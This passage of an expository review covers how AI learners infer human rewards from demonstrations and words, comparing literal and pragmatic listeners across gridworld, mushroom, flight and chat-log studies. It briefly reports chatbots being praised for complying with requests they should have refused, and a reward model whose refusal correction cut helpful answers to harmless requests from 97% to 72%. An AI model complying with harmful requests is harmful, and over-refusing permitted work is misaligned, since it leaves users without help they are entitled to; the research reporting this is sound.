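To measure the gain and loss with real people, Milli and Dragan reused an experiment from *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016). Sixty people recruited online steered through a grid of coloured tiles towards a goal. Each of three tile colours was either safe or lost the player two points, which gives eight possible reward functions, and the participants knew which colours were safe. One group earned points only for their own route. The other group were also told that another person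 would watch their route and then play on a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus.

The teaching group took detours over several safe colours and revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 in the other group. Ho and colleagues ran a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that nobody is teaching, on both sets of routes. It recovered the rewards more accurately from the teaching group's routes, as expected from the middle inequality in the ranking.

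Milli and Dragan then gave the routes to a literal and a pedagogic learner and counted how often each learner's best guess was the true reward. The pedagogic learner did worst with the group that was not teaching, as the theorem predicts. But with the teaching group, the literal learner did slightly better than the pedagogic one. The difference was not statistically significant, but the theorem predicts the opposite. On these figures $a$ is zero or slightly negative, so the pedagogic reading would not be justified even if everyone were teaching.

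This happened even though the pedagogic learner used a leading model from cognitive science, with parameters chosen to match the same participants. When Milli and Dragan replaced the participants with simulated people who followed the model exactly, the pedagogic learner performed clearly better than its rival. The problem therefore came from differences between real teachers and the model's teachers.

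Some people in the teaching group were not teaching, or not in the way the model expects. The teaching model described 70.0% of the teaching group better than the literal model did, while the literal model described 89.7% of the other group better. Teaching was also partial in a simpler task in Ho and colleagues' paper. People who had to show a partner where a goal was took the most revealing path on an average of 1.82 out of 3 occasions, compared with 1.05 for people who only had to reach the goal.

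Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which only 70% of people taught, and the pedagogic learner's accuracy dropped ten percentage points to 90%. They also simulated people who mix the two styles from one move to the next. When everyone taught half the time, the pedagogic learner still reached 97%, but when the proportion varied between people as much as it did in the data, its accuracy was again 90%. The literal learner's accuracy hardly changed in any of these simulations.

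Even at 90%, the pedagogic learner outperformed the literal one, so the mixture explains only part of the pedagogic learner's poor result with real people. Milli and Dragan infer that the participants also departed from the model in ways nobody has identified, and that the literal learner was more robust to these departures. This is a stronger reason to prefer the literal learner than the theorem gives, but it rests on one task and one model of teaching.

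### When the better predictor infers worse

Giving the pedagogic learner a more accurate model of people does not always help it find the reward. The mixed model predicted the teaching group's moves far better than either pure model, yet a learner that used it did no better at finding the reward. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with a small example. Translated from their symbols into travellers and phrases, the example has nine requests and two models, which agree about airline-lovers and disagree about price-lovers.

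| | "the JetBlue one" | "the early one" | "the cheap one" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests by airline-lovers | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Requests by price-lovers | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Airline-lovers, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Price-lovers, model 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Price-lovers, model 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The predictive likelihood is the probability that a model assigns to all nine requests, given who made them. It is $(2/3)^6(1/3)^3$, or about 0.0033, for model 1 and $(2/3)^4(1/3)^5$, or about 0.0008, for model 2, so model 1 is clearly the better predictor.

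The inferential likelihood is the probability that a learner gives to the nine true rewards after applying Bayes' theorem to the requests, starting from even odds. Under both models, "the JetBlue one" and "the cheap one" settle the question, so only the three requests for "the early one" matter. Model 1 gives each kind of traveller a probability of 1/2 after that phrase, which makes $(1/2)^3 = 1/8$. Model 2 gives airline-lovers 1/3 and price-lovers 2/3, which makes

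$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 = \tfrac{4}{27} \approx 0.148$$

This exceeds 1/8, so the worse predictor is the better guide to what people want. (The paper prints the exponent as 3, which would reverse the result, but its own table of probabilities gives 2.)

However, the example also depends on the learner wrongly assuming that both kinds of traveller are equally common, when price-lovers made six of the nine requests. Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly and scores lower only because of this false prior, which model 2's mistake happens to offset. If the learner starts from the true proportions, model 1 scores 4/27 (about 0.148) and model 2 scores 16/125 (0.128), so the better predictor gets the higher score.

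When two speaker models are both imperfect, the one that predicts people's words better can still lead to worse inferences about the reward, even if the learner's prior is right. For example, one model might be wrong about how often everybody, whatever their reward, says "please", and another about how often people who care about price say "the usual". The first can easily predict worse overall, but only the second misleads the learner about the reward. Testing how well a speaker model predicts people's words is therefore a poor substitute for testing the inferences a learner draws with it.

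### The case for reading people as teachers

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) reply to Milli and Dragan that a pedagogic learner gives people more control over what it does. Suppose the learner watching the walker starts out 70% sure that the grass is fine to walk on, but it is off limits. The walker can only show this by keeping to the pavement. A literal learner considers that at most twice as likely if the grass is off limits as if it is fine, so its probability that the grass is off limits rises from 30% to at most 46%, and it still thinks the grass is probably fine.

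Assuming a more rational walker doesn't help, because someone who is free to use either route will still take the pavement half of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. If $k$ actions are optimal under the true goal and $m$ under its only rival, and the person takes one that is optimal under both, then a literal learner with prior $q$ in the true goal ends up, for a perfectly rational person, at

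$$\frac{mq}{mq + k(1-q)}$$

In their main example, a person and a robot stack blocks into one of two shapes, with $k=1$ and $m=2$ as in the walker example. If the robot's prior probability for the right shape is below 1/3, no move by the person can stop it from completing the wrong one. A pedagogic robot interprets the person's move as a deliberate signal, so this limit no longer applies.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this responsiveness is worth having even if the robot's model of the person is inaccurate. But a learner that responds more strongly to signals also does so to things that only look like signals, so it would be just as certain about the grass after watching someone who took the pavement out of habit. The ceiling also matters less for speech than for blocks, because a speaker can usually get past it by being explicit. A literal learner learns nothing new from hearing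 "the JetBlue one" for the hundredth time, but it can learn from "I prefer JetBlue".

### From demonstrations to words

Milli and Dragan's data are routes across a grid, so they show how people teach by demonstration. Teaching with words may fail in different situations. *Show or Tell?* compared the two in a cooperative game and found that words lost more of their effectiveness than demonstrations did when teacher and learner could not see the same things, although demonstrations were less likely to convey nuances.

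*Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz, 2024) gives a closer counterpart in language to the four pairings. It simulates a listener who must pick the right image out of five from a one- or two-word message naming the image's colour, shape or both. A plain speaker, who expects a literal listener, uses 1.24 words on average, compared with 1.09 for a concise speaker, who expects a pragmatic listener.

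| | Concise speaker | Plain speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic listener | 81.2% | 85.6% |
| Literal listener | 80.5% | 85.5% |

The pragmatic listener gains 0.7 percentage points over the literal one with the concise speaker and loses nothing with the plain speaker. The threshold is therefore zero, and a listener in this game should always be pragmatic. Listeners also did better with the plain speaker when they had to learn what the words meant. Pragmatic listeners reached 84.8% after learning from the plain speaker and 83.2% after learning from the concise one, while literal listeners reached 80.7% and 79.1%.

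These results favour the pragmatic listener more than the gridworld results do, but the test was also easier. Both speakers want the listener to find the right image, and the plain one only spells out more. Neither resembles the traveller who tosses a coin. The listener also only has to identify the image the speaker is describing, whereas a reward learner has to infer a reward the speaker may not be talking about at all. Pragmatic listeners have also beaten literal ones on people's own utterances, in work by Lin and colleagues and by Sumers and colleagues, but those speakers had reason to be helpful.

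### Speakers who plan from their own point of view

To teach someone, a speaker has to keep track of what the listener knows. *When do speakers take into account common ground?* (Keysar and Horton, 1996) reports an experiment suggesting that speakers do this late, if at all. According to *Common Ground*, a page from a University of Edinburgh course on pragmatics, a speaker in the experiment describes a triangle to a listener. The speaker can also see a smaller triangle, which is sometimes hidden from the listener. When it is hidden, "the triangle" is enough, and "the big triangle" makes sense only from the speaker's side. Speakers with unlimited time said "big" only when the listener could see both triangles. Under time pressure, they stopped taking the listener's view into account. Keysar and Horton interpret this to mean that people first plan an utterance without considering the listener,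 then check it if they have time.

Reminders do little to change this. Damen, van der Wijst and colleagues (2018), in *Perspective-Taking in Referential Communication*, had pairs of students play a similar game. Some speakers had to mark which figures their partner could see before each description, but still mentioned differences that only they could know about. In an earlier study they describe, speakers were more likely to reveal a hidden object when they had a motive to keep it secret. But they also cite experiments in which speakers took the listener's view into account from the start, and others in which speakers adapted after repeated feedback.

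A reward learner may find a purpose in words that had none. Suppose the page shows a single JetBlue flight, and the traveller asks for "the cheap JetBlue flight" because they saw a more expensive one on their phone that morning. "JetBlue" is enough to identify the flight, so a learner that assumes the traveller is teaching it will treat "cheap" as a hint that they care about price. But a traveller who cared about the airline instead would have been just as likely to add the word after seeing the more expensive flight. The true likelihood ratio between caring about price and caring about the airline is therefore 1, however carefully the traveller chose the words.

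### Willing teachers who misjudge the learner

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) points out that reward learning still typically assumes the human teacher is optimal or noisily optimal. People can fall well short of that even when they are trying hard. In *When teaching breaks down*, Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018) told 20 people that a machine lit up whenever two particular blocks out of five were on top of it. These teachers then chose examples for learners who knew nothing about the machine. They gave 8.2 examples on average, though three would have satisfied the instructions, and rated their confidence that a learner would understand at 6.05 out of 7.

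Each set of examples went to ten learners. Only half of the 200 learners could say, with at most one mistake, which of the 31 possible combinations of blocks would work. Some had thought of rules that the teachers never thought to rule out, such as that the distance between the blocks mattered, or that their letters had to spell a word. When Aboody and colleagues showed new learners two similar machines before giving them the same examples, so that they would consider only combinations of blocks, the share who described the rule correctly rose from 52% to 75%.

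The examples were good, but they were aimed at a learner that considers fewer possibilities. The pedagogic human in Milli and Dragan's model can't make this mistake, because the model assumes that person knows exactly how the literal learner thinks. Someone talking to an AI has to guess what it might be considering, and will probably guess less well than someone teaching another person. If a traveller never mentions baggage fees because it hasn't occurred to them that the learner might think the fees matter, a pedagogic learner will misjudge why they left the fees out.

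Aboody and colleagues also ran two idealised learners on the teachers' examples. With a list of 30 simple rules to choose from, a learner that assumed the examples came from a teacher became at least 95% sure of the right rule for 15 of the 20 teachers, compared with 13 for a learner that didn't assume this. With 120 rules, the numbers were 5 and 2. The gain $a$ from assuming a teacher was positive, unlike in the gridworld, but much smaller than the effect of having fewer rules to consider.

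Feedback from the learner can improve the teaching. In two online experiments with 312 adults in total, *A hierarchical Bayesian model of adaptive teaching* (2024) found that teachers adjusted their examples to learners' feedback, and that learners gave more feedback when the examples didn't suit what they already knew. This fits Milli and Dragan's proposal to build learners that people find easier to teach, instead of learners that assume better teachers. They add that simpler learners might be better, if simplicity makes them easier to teach.

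### Complaints and rephrasings in chat logs

Most people who use a chatbot are not trying to train it. They want a chart or a letter, and if the answer isn't good enough they complain or ask again. Their reactions are plentiful and cost developers almost nothing, so several research groups have tried to learn from them. A common source is WildChat, a dataset of one million conversations with ChatGPT. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), the conversations took place between April 2023 and May 2024, so the users were reacting to models that are now old.

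Researchers disagree about how much feedback such logs contain. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) hand-labelled 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS, a site where people compare models, and found feedback in more than half of the users' later messages, most of it negative. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found no explicit feedback in 82%, criticism in 17% and praise in 1%.

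Different definitions probably explain part of the gap. Liu, Zhang and Choi count a rephrased request, or a question about a missing detail, as criticism of the previous answer. But a user who asks for labels on a chart's axis may be pointing out a fault or may just have thought of the next step. Whoever annotates the logs has to decide which, and so applies a speaker model before training begins. A lack of feedback is just as hard to interpret. When Peng and colleagues checked a sample by hand, about 86% of the messages without feedback were new requests, which could come from satisfied users or from users who had given up.

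Praise can also mislead developers if they treat it as evidence of how the assistant should behave. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that the messages leading up to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that users tended to praise a model for complying with requests it should have refused. Such praise is still good evidence that these users got what they wanted.

Liu, Zhang and Choi tested the value of user feedback by training two small models towards answers that users had praised and away from answers they had criticised. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, Vicuna-7B's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with feedback from LMSYS and to 24.3 with feedback from WildChat. Mistral-7B, which started far lower, barely changed with the LMSYS feedback and improved with the WildChat feedback.

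Liu, Zhang and Choi also had a stronger model rewrite the criticised answers, either with the user's complaint in view or from the original request alone. With the WildChat data, training on rewrites that used the complaint improved Vicuna's score on the short questions of MT-Bench (6.86 instead of 6.38) but lowered it on WildBench (23.4 instead of 28.0). Mistral's WildBench score was also lower (31.8 instead of 51.7). One explanation they offer is that the WildBench requests are already clear, and that a model trained to infer unspoken wishes follows the stated request less closely. If so, these models made the pedagogic learner's mistake of reading more into the words than the user meant.

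Feedback that people didn't intend as teaching can still be useful after careful filtering. Peng and colleagues discarded the ambiguous messages, kept about 186,000 reactions and used them to train a reward model, which scores answers by how much people are expected to like them. On standard tests, it roughly matched reward models trained on judgements people had made specifically for training, and it did better on some.

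The filtering included a correction for users who had objected when the chatbot rightly refused a request. About 572 cases, or 0.3% of the data, needed it. With the correction, the smaller version of the reward model preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% without it. But the model's accuracy on harmless requests that deserved a helpful answer fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

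## What the speaker's words are meant to achieve

A traveller who says "the JetBlue one" may be stating a lasting preference for JetBlue or only telling the learner which of today's flights to book. Both readings lead to the same booking today, so the traveller has no reason to clarify which they mean. The learner has to decide between them later, when it books a flight on its own.

Suppose the learner considers the two readings equally likely. If the phrase expresses a lasting preference, a traveller who values the airline says it 82% of the time and one who values price says it 18% of the time, as in the original example. If it only picks out today's flight, both kinds of traveller say it half the time. The averages are 66% and 34%, so hearing the phrase raises the probability that the traveller values the airline to 0.66 instead of 0.82. If the next page also has a flight worth 0.7 to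 either kind of traveller, the learner now books that flight instead of JetBlue.

In 2022, two research groups built speaker models that account for this question of scope and tested them on people's words. One group gave the speaker a horizon, which is the number of future choices the words are meant to guide, and the other gave the speaker a mixture of two motives.

### Present and future reward

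Sumers and colleagues assume that a helpful speaker chooses words to increase the rewards the listener will earn after hearing them. In their mushroom task, a mushroom's value is the sum of its colour and texture values. Green is worth 2 points, red 0 and blue −2, while spotted is worth 1, solid 0 and striped −1. Each patch has three of the nine kinds of mushroom, and the listener picks one.

The present utility of an utterance is the reward it leads to in the patch the speaker can see:

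$$U_{\text{present}}(u \mid s, w) = \sum_{a \in s} R(a, w)\,P_{L_0}(a \mid u, s)$$

Here $P_{L_0}(a \mid u, s)$ is the probability that a literal listener picks mushroom $a$ from patch $s$ after hearing $u$. The future utility averages the same quantity over every patch the listener might visit later:

$$U_{\text{future}}(u \mid w) = \sum_{s} P(s)\,U_{\text{present}}(u \mid s, w)$$

The horizon $H$ sets the balance between the two:

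$$U(u \mid w, s, H) = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{H}\Big)\,U_{\text{future}}$$

This utility replaces informativeness in the RSA speaker's rule and is still multiplied by β. With a horizon of 1, only the visible patch counts, and with a horizon of 4, the later patches get three quarters of the weight.

The speaker can give an instruction or a description. A literal listener told to take the spotted red mushroom takes one if it is available and otherwise picks at random. A literal listener told "green is +2" believes this, assumes every other feature is worth zero, and usually picks the mushroom that looks best under those values. The table applies these rules to a patch with a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a solid red one (0) and a solid blue one (−2).

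| Utterance | This patch | Later patches | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Spotted is +1" | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| "Spotted is +2" (false) | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| "Green is +2" | −0.33 | 1.28 | −0.33 | 0.47 | 0.87 |

The instruction is best for someone who cares only about this patch. When there are four patches to cover, the best of the five remarks is the one about green, even though this patch has no green mushroom. Sumers and colleagues simulated speakers on all 84 possible patches and found the same shift from instructions to descriptions as the horizon grew. Instructions became more useful as patches got larger, because one feature is less likely to single out the best of many mushrooms. A traveller looking at a page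 of 40 flights has a similar reason to name the flight, whatever they think about future trips.

### Assuming too long a horizon

A pragmatic listener needs a value for the horizon $H$ to infer rewards from words. In a shorter companion paper, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) simulated what happens when that value is wrong. Their speakers cared only about the visible patch, while the listener assumed horizons from 1 to 10. The pragmatic listener earned more in later patches than a literal one when it assumed the right horizon, but it generalised too far and earned less when the assumed horizon was too long. Similarly, a learner that treats a single remark, "the JetBlue one", as a rule for the whole year can do worse than one that forgets the remark.

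The simulation probably exaggerates the danger because its formula sums the rewards from all $H$ patches instead of averaging them. The sum is $H$ times the average, and β multiplies the utility, so a listener that assumes a horizon of 10 also treats the speaker as ten times as reliable. Some of the damage may come from that overconfidence rather than from the mistake about scope. The mushroom paper divides by $H$, which separates the two errors.

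Both papers propose that the listener infer the horizon along with the reward. It considers several horizons and adds up the probabilities:

$$P_{L_1}(w \mid u, s) \propto \sum_H P_{S_1}(u \mid w, s, H)\,P(H)\,P(w)$$

The listener can infer the speaker's horizon because the type of utterance is evidence about it. With β at 3 and the patch in the table, a speaker with a horizon of 1 is about 55 times as likely to give the instruction as to say "green is +2". A speaker with a horizon of 4 is nearly four times as likely to say "green is +2" as to give the instruction. In the simulation, the listener that inferred the horizon drew more cautious conclusions and avoided the losses that came from assuming a particular horizon.

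### The mushroom experiment

Sumers and colleagues then collected advice from 119 people online and kept the data from the 99 who passed comprehension and attention checks. Each participant learned what every feature was worth and advised 28 tourists, which gave 2,772 utterances. Participants could see one patch on each tourist's route and knew whether the tourist would go on to visit zero, one or three others (horizons of 1, 2 and 4). They chose "the most helpful utterance" from menus with nine instructions and 16 descriptions, and never found out how the tourists fared.

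As the model predicts, participants mostly gave instructions when the tourist had only one patch to visit and descriptions when there were more. The researchers then gave every utterance to several listeners and calculated the average reward each listener would earn over all possible patches. Picking at random earns 0, and perfect knowledge earns 1.75.

They also measured how much the advice helped a listener that then learns from its own experience. This listener makes 25 picks, sees a noisy reward after each one and updates its beliefs. Its regret is the total reward it loses by not always taking the best mushroom available.

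| Listener | Future reward | Regret after 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

All four pragmatic listeners did better than the literal one, including the one that always assumed a horizon of 4, even though about a third of the advice was for tourists with only one patch to visit. So on average, assuming too long a horizon did less harm here than assuming one that was too short, which is the reverse of what the simulation would suggest.

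Oddly, the listener that inferred the horizon earned slightly more than the one that knew it, by a small but statistically significant 0.011. Sumers and colleagues conclude that participants did not follow the model exactly even when the experiment fixed the horizon. Someone who knows that a tourist will visit four patches may still give advice about the first one, and a listener that infers the horizon from the advice can allow for this. The listener that knew the horizon had lower regret, however, so neither is clearly better.

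The literal listener incurs part of its regret by taking the mushroom it was told to take whenever that mushroom is available, even after its own experience suggests that another is better. In 57% of their instructions, people named a kind of mushroom that was not the best overall.

Future reward also depended on β. With the horizon known, it was 0.87 at a β of 1, 0.93 at 2 and 3, and 0.89 at 10. With the horizon inferred, it was 0.85 at 1, 0.94 at 3 and 0.91 at 10. All of these scores are above the literal listener's 0.79. But each listener heard only one utterance, so the experiment could not show the growing overconfidence that a high β causes when a listener hears many requests from the same person.

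Two features of the design make the pragmatic listeners look somewhat better than they would elsewhere. Sumers and colleagues chose a β of 3 because it gave the highest future reward on these same utterances. And although they shuffled which colours and textures were valuable, all participants had the same underlying pattern of values. The experiment therefore shows that the listener can recover one reward function from many people's advice, but not that it can tell people with different preferences apart.

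### Honest descriptions

Compared with a literal reading, the pragmatic reading with an inferred horizon gained 0.42 on the 1,203 instructions but lost 0.07 on the 1,569 descriptions, for an overall gain of 0.15. A listener that interpreted instructions pragmatically and descriptions literally would have earned about 0.97, more than any listener in the table.

The gain on instructions is large because a literal listener gets so little from them. The named mushroom appears in a third of later patches, and in the others the listener picks at random, so on average it gets a quarter of the named mushroom's value. If speakers always named the best mushroom on display, a literal listener would average 0.44 in later patches, so an extra 0.42 nearly doubles that. The pragmatic listener also learns that the speaker preferred this mushroom to the other two, so it can infer something about colours and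 textures it will meet again.

With descriptions, the pragmatic listener went wrong because its speaker model predicts exaggeration. In the earlier table, the false "spotted is +2" scores higher than the true "spotted is +1" at every horizon. A literal listener who believes that spots are worth 1 still picks another mushroom about 9% of the time in that patch, and overstating the value makes this less likely. With β at 3, the model predicts that a speaker at that patch will choose the false version 1.7 times as often as the true one at a horizon of 1, and 1.35 times as often at a horizon of 4. A pragmatic listener that hears "spotted is +1" therefore still considers +2 plausible. But the participants nearly always gave the true number, so the literal listener was right to believe it.

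Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues had already found this tendency in simulated speakers in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021). They compared a speaker who only wants the listener to have true beliefs with one who wants the listener to earn as much as possible from the current options. The first always told the truth, and its listeners earned 0.54 both on the current options and on others. The second told the truth 36% of the time, and its listeners earned 1.28 on the current options but 0.52 on others. The reward-maximising speaker became more truthful when it took a larger set of options into account, because a false belief that helps with one choice tends to make other choices worse.

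An exaggeration can be false as a general claim but still serve the speaker's immediate purpose. For example, someone might say "JetBlue is the only airline worth flying" to settle today's booking. A learner that takes this as a lasting description of the speaker's preferences will pay too much for JetBlue on later trips.

It is less certain how honest speakers are outside the experiment. Participants had just passed a test on the exact feature values, and the attention checks excluded anyone who often chose a false value. Those checks offered only +1 and −1, so they could not screen out people who exaggerate, but they may have suggested that accuracy was the goal. Participants also got no feedback that could have taught them that overstatement works. In everyday talk, as Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024) point out in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*,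 people round the time or leave out details to be more helpful.

A speaker model could give the speaker both aims. Sumers, Ho and colleagues, in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, develop one in which the speaker cares about what the listener believes as well as what the listener does. Schematically, the utility becomes

$$U = \lambda\,U_{\text{truth}} + (1-\lambda)\,U_{\text{reward}}$$

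where λ is the weight on truth. A high λ would have suited the mushroom participants. For a traveller who says "literally any flight but the 6 a.m. one", it would be too high. The learner would then have one more number to estimate for each speaker.

### Flight requests from good communicators

Lin and colleagues represent scope with a mixture. The probability that their speaker says $u$ is

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid w, s) = \alpha\,P_{\text{action}}(u \mid w, s) + (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{reward}}(u \mid w)$$

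In the first part, the speaker finds the best flight on the page and says something that would lead a listener to choose it. In the second, the speaker describes what they care about, regardless of which flights are on the page. The weight α measures what Lin and colleagues call nearsightedness. They set it to 0.5 for every speaker and request.

The calculation at the start of this section used the same formula. Averaging probabilities limits how much a learner can conclude from one request. If both phrases identify today's flight equally well, $P_{\text{action}}$ is 0.5 under either reward. Even if only airline-lovers would ever describe themselves with "the JetBlue one", the likelihood ratio would be

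$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0} = 3$$

and the learner could not go above 0.75 after one request. With a fixed horizon, the mushroom model has no such ceiling, because its average is inside the exponent and β can magnify any difference.

Lin and colleagues collected requests by pairing online workers as customer and assistant. The customer received secret weights on eight flight features, such as carrier and price, and began by describing the best of three flights. In each later round, the assistant saw three new flights and could either guess the best one or ask for another description. A correct guess earned 25 points, a wrong guess lost 100, and asking lost 20. The instructions described a customer who hopes the assistant will eventually book without help, so customers had good reason to reveal lasting preferences. The workers played 813 games and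 produced 2,568 utterances.

After every request, each model chose a flight from each of 1,000 new sets of three, where guessing would be right a third of the time. The full model chose correctly 59.1% of the time. A model that used only the flight the customer had referred to reached 52.8%, and one that used only the description of the reward reached 57.8%. Knowing three of the eight weights exactly, and nothing about the rest, would give 60.2%.

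Early on, a customer's words are more useful evidence than the flights they pick, because people tend to mention the features they feel most strongly about. The choices become more useful later, since new requests often repeat those features while each new flight picked still gives some information about all eight.

Lin and colleagues also tried an oracle that picks the better of the two single-source models in each round. It reached 62.9%, so a learner that adjusts α to the request could do better. But the oracle uses the right answers to choose, which no real learner could do, and its choices don't always match what a speaker seems to mean. For example, the model that used only the flight was 37 percentage points more accurate on "The cheaper the better", even though the remark sounds like a general rule. The flight gives a little information about each of the seven features that the remark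 leaves out.

The test games were the 91 with the highest scores, about one in nine. A high score means a human partner worked out what the customer wanted, so the selection favours customers who express themselves clearly. A model that assumes speakers reveal their preferences should do well with such people. The other games were used for training and development, so the results don't show how much of the advantage would remain with typical customers.

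### What "literal" means in each study

These results favour the pragmatic listener, but in the gridworld experiment the literal learner did slightly better even when people were trying to teach. The results differ partly because "literal" refers to two different learners.

Milli and Dragan's literal robot infers rewards from the route by assuming that the person is simply pursuing the goal. The literal listener in the mushroom experiment carries out an instruction where it can, but learns nothing from it about the rewards of colours or textures. The closest match to Milli and Dragan's robot is instead the pragmatic listener that assumes a horizon of 1, because it treats the advice as an attempt to get the best mushroom from this patch. In the flight study, the closest match is the model that uses only the chosen flight.

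| Study | Obeys, infers nothing | Infers from the choice alone | Expects wider information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, people teaching | not tested | slightly better | slightly worse |
| Mushrooms, future reward | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.91 to 0.94 |
| Flights, accuracy | not tested | 52.8% | 59.1% |

After this correction, the mushroom listener keeps most of its advantage, and the flight model keeps all of its advantage. The definitions therefore explain why the pragmatic gain looks so large in the mushroom paper, but not why the middle and right-hand columns rank differently across the studies.

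One likely reason is how the researchers fitted their models. Milli and Dragan chose parameters to match people's routes, which does not guarantee good inferences about the reward. Sumers and colleagues chose β based on how good the resulting inferences were. Lin and colleagues trained the parts of their speaker model on people's requests from the same game.

A learner also has to infer less from words than from routes. A person in the gridworld has to signal through detours, which a learner can easily misread. "Green is +2" states part of the reward outright, and a request for "the JetBlue flight" at least names a feature. The speakers were unusually suitable as well, since the mushroom participants knew how far ahead to plan and the flight customers came from the most successful games. This is consistent with Milli and Dragan's theorem and suggests that these two studies contained few non-teachers.

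### Scope in assistants that remember

The same question arises whenever a user corrects a chatbot with long-term memory. "Keep it shorter" may apply to this email or to every email from now on. Current systems rarely estimate a horizon, and evidence suggests they tend to assume a long one. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models apply a user's stored preferences in messages to third parties, where some of those preferences are inappropriate. The models that followed preferences most faithfully also misapplied them most often, and neither reasoning nor explicit prompts to be selective fully solved the problem. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that models given a memory of the user paid more attention to it than to the user's question.

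Developers have mostly responded by sorting feedback before storing it. *MemBubble* (2026) screens memories with a prompt that rejects one-off requests for help and preferences tied to a particular text, such as how to translate it. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) splits a user's message into parts and checks, for each part, whether every fully valid answer to the original task would have to satisfy it. A part that passes changes the model's default behaviour. A request for a kitchen analogy fails because an answer without one could be perfectly valid, so the model learns it only as a conditional refinement. An unrelated request, such as one for a poem, does not change the model at all.

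This rule depends on the task and does not infer what the speaker had in mind. A user who wants kitchen analogies in every explanation would fail the test each time they asked, while someone who wants a strict word limit only once could pass. Asking people for their reasons gives more direct evidence. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) used both the mushroom and flight tasks, and asked people which features mattered as well as which option they preferred. This produced accurate rewards from fewer comparisons without significantly increasing people's effort.

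*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turns corrections to coding agents into rules with a stated scope, such as a single project. The system does not store instructions specific to one task, and it leaves a rule inactive if its scope is unclear. A user's current instructions always override the stored rules. On new tasks from ClawArena, a benchmark for agents, the system with GPT-5.6 Sol violated users' preferences 39% of the time, compared with 82% for the best competing method.

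Careful scoping may have contributed little to that improvement. In a separate test on 29 preference checks taken from real coding sessions, agents often failed to follow the right rule even when they had seen it. They complied 55.0% of the time when they saw every stored rule and 54.0% when they saw only the relevant ones. Compliance rose to 70.1% when the rules also had explicit conditions and a checker compared the agent's work against them.

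The main comparison also used simulated users, whose profiles specify each preference along with its conditions and exceptions. *Learning What to Keep* (2026) generates its training feedback similarly. Fixed rules first classify a complaint as being about a lasting preference or a local requirement, and a small language model then words it without adding anything. Requests from such users always have a definite scope. A real person who types "keep it shorter" may not have thought beyond the email in front of them, in which case there is no intended scope for the system to recover.

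## Reading too much into what was not said

Suppose a traveller has asked for "the cheap one" five times and has never mentioned legroom. A pragmatic listener treats that silence as evidence. The speaker's rule divides the score of the chosen phrase by the total score of every phrase the learner thinks the speaker could have said, so each of those phrases affects the inference even if nobody says it. If the traveller never considered some of them, the learner draws conclusions from a choice the traveller never made, even if the traveller is rational and helpful.

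### The traveller who never mentions legroom

The learner knows that this traveller likes low fares. It considers it equally likely that they also care about legroom or are indifferent to it. As before, β is 3 and a phrase that names a valued feature is 4.48 times as likely as one that doesn't. The learner's list has three phrases: "the cheap one", "the early one" (which names a feature neither kind of traveller values) and "the one with more legroom". Then

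$$P(\text{cheap} \mid \text{cares}) = \frac{4.48}{4.48+1+4.48} \approx 0.45, \qquad P(\text{cheap} \mid \text{indifferent}) = \frac{4.48}{4.48+1+1} \approx 0.69$$

Now suppose the traveller did not know they could ask for legroom. They were choosing between two phrases, and both kinds of traveller say "the cheap one" with probability 4.48/5.48, or 0.82, so the requests contain no information about legroom.

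| Phrases on the list | Cares about legroom, after one request | After five requests |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, early, more legroom | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Cheap, early | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The request "the early one" would have misled the learner just as much. Any request that leaves out legroom multiplies the learner's odds that the traveller is indifferent to it by 9.96/6.48, or 1.54, so more data makes the error worse. The error can also change what the learner books. If extra legroom is worth 1 to a traveller who cares about it and costs the equivalent of 0.3, a learner that puts the probability that the traveller cares at 0.50 buys it, while one that puts it at 0.10 doesn't.

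If the traveller knows about legroom but the learner's list lacks it, the learner stays at 0.50 when it should have dropped to 0.10. This opposite mistake is easier to notice because the first request for more legroom shows that the list is incomplete, whereas no single request can show that the list includes a phrase it should have left off.

### Phrases that may not have come to mind

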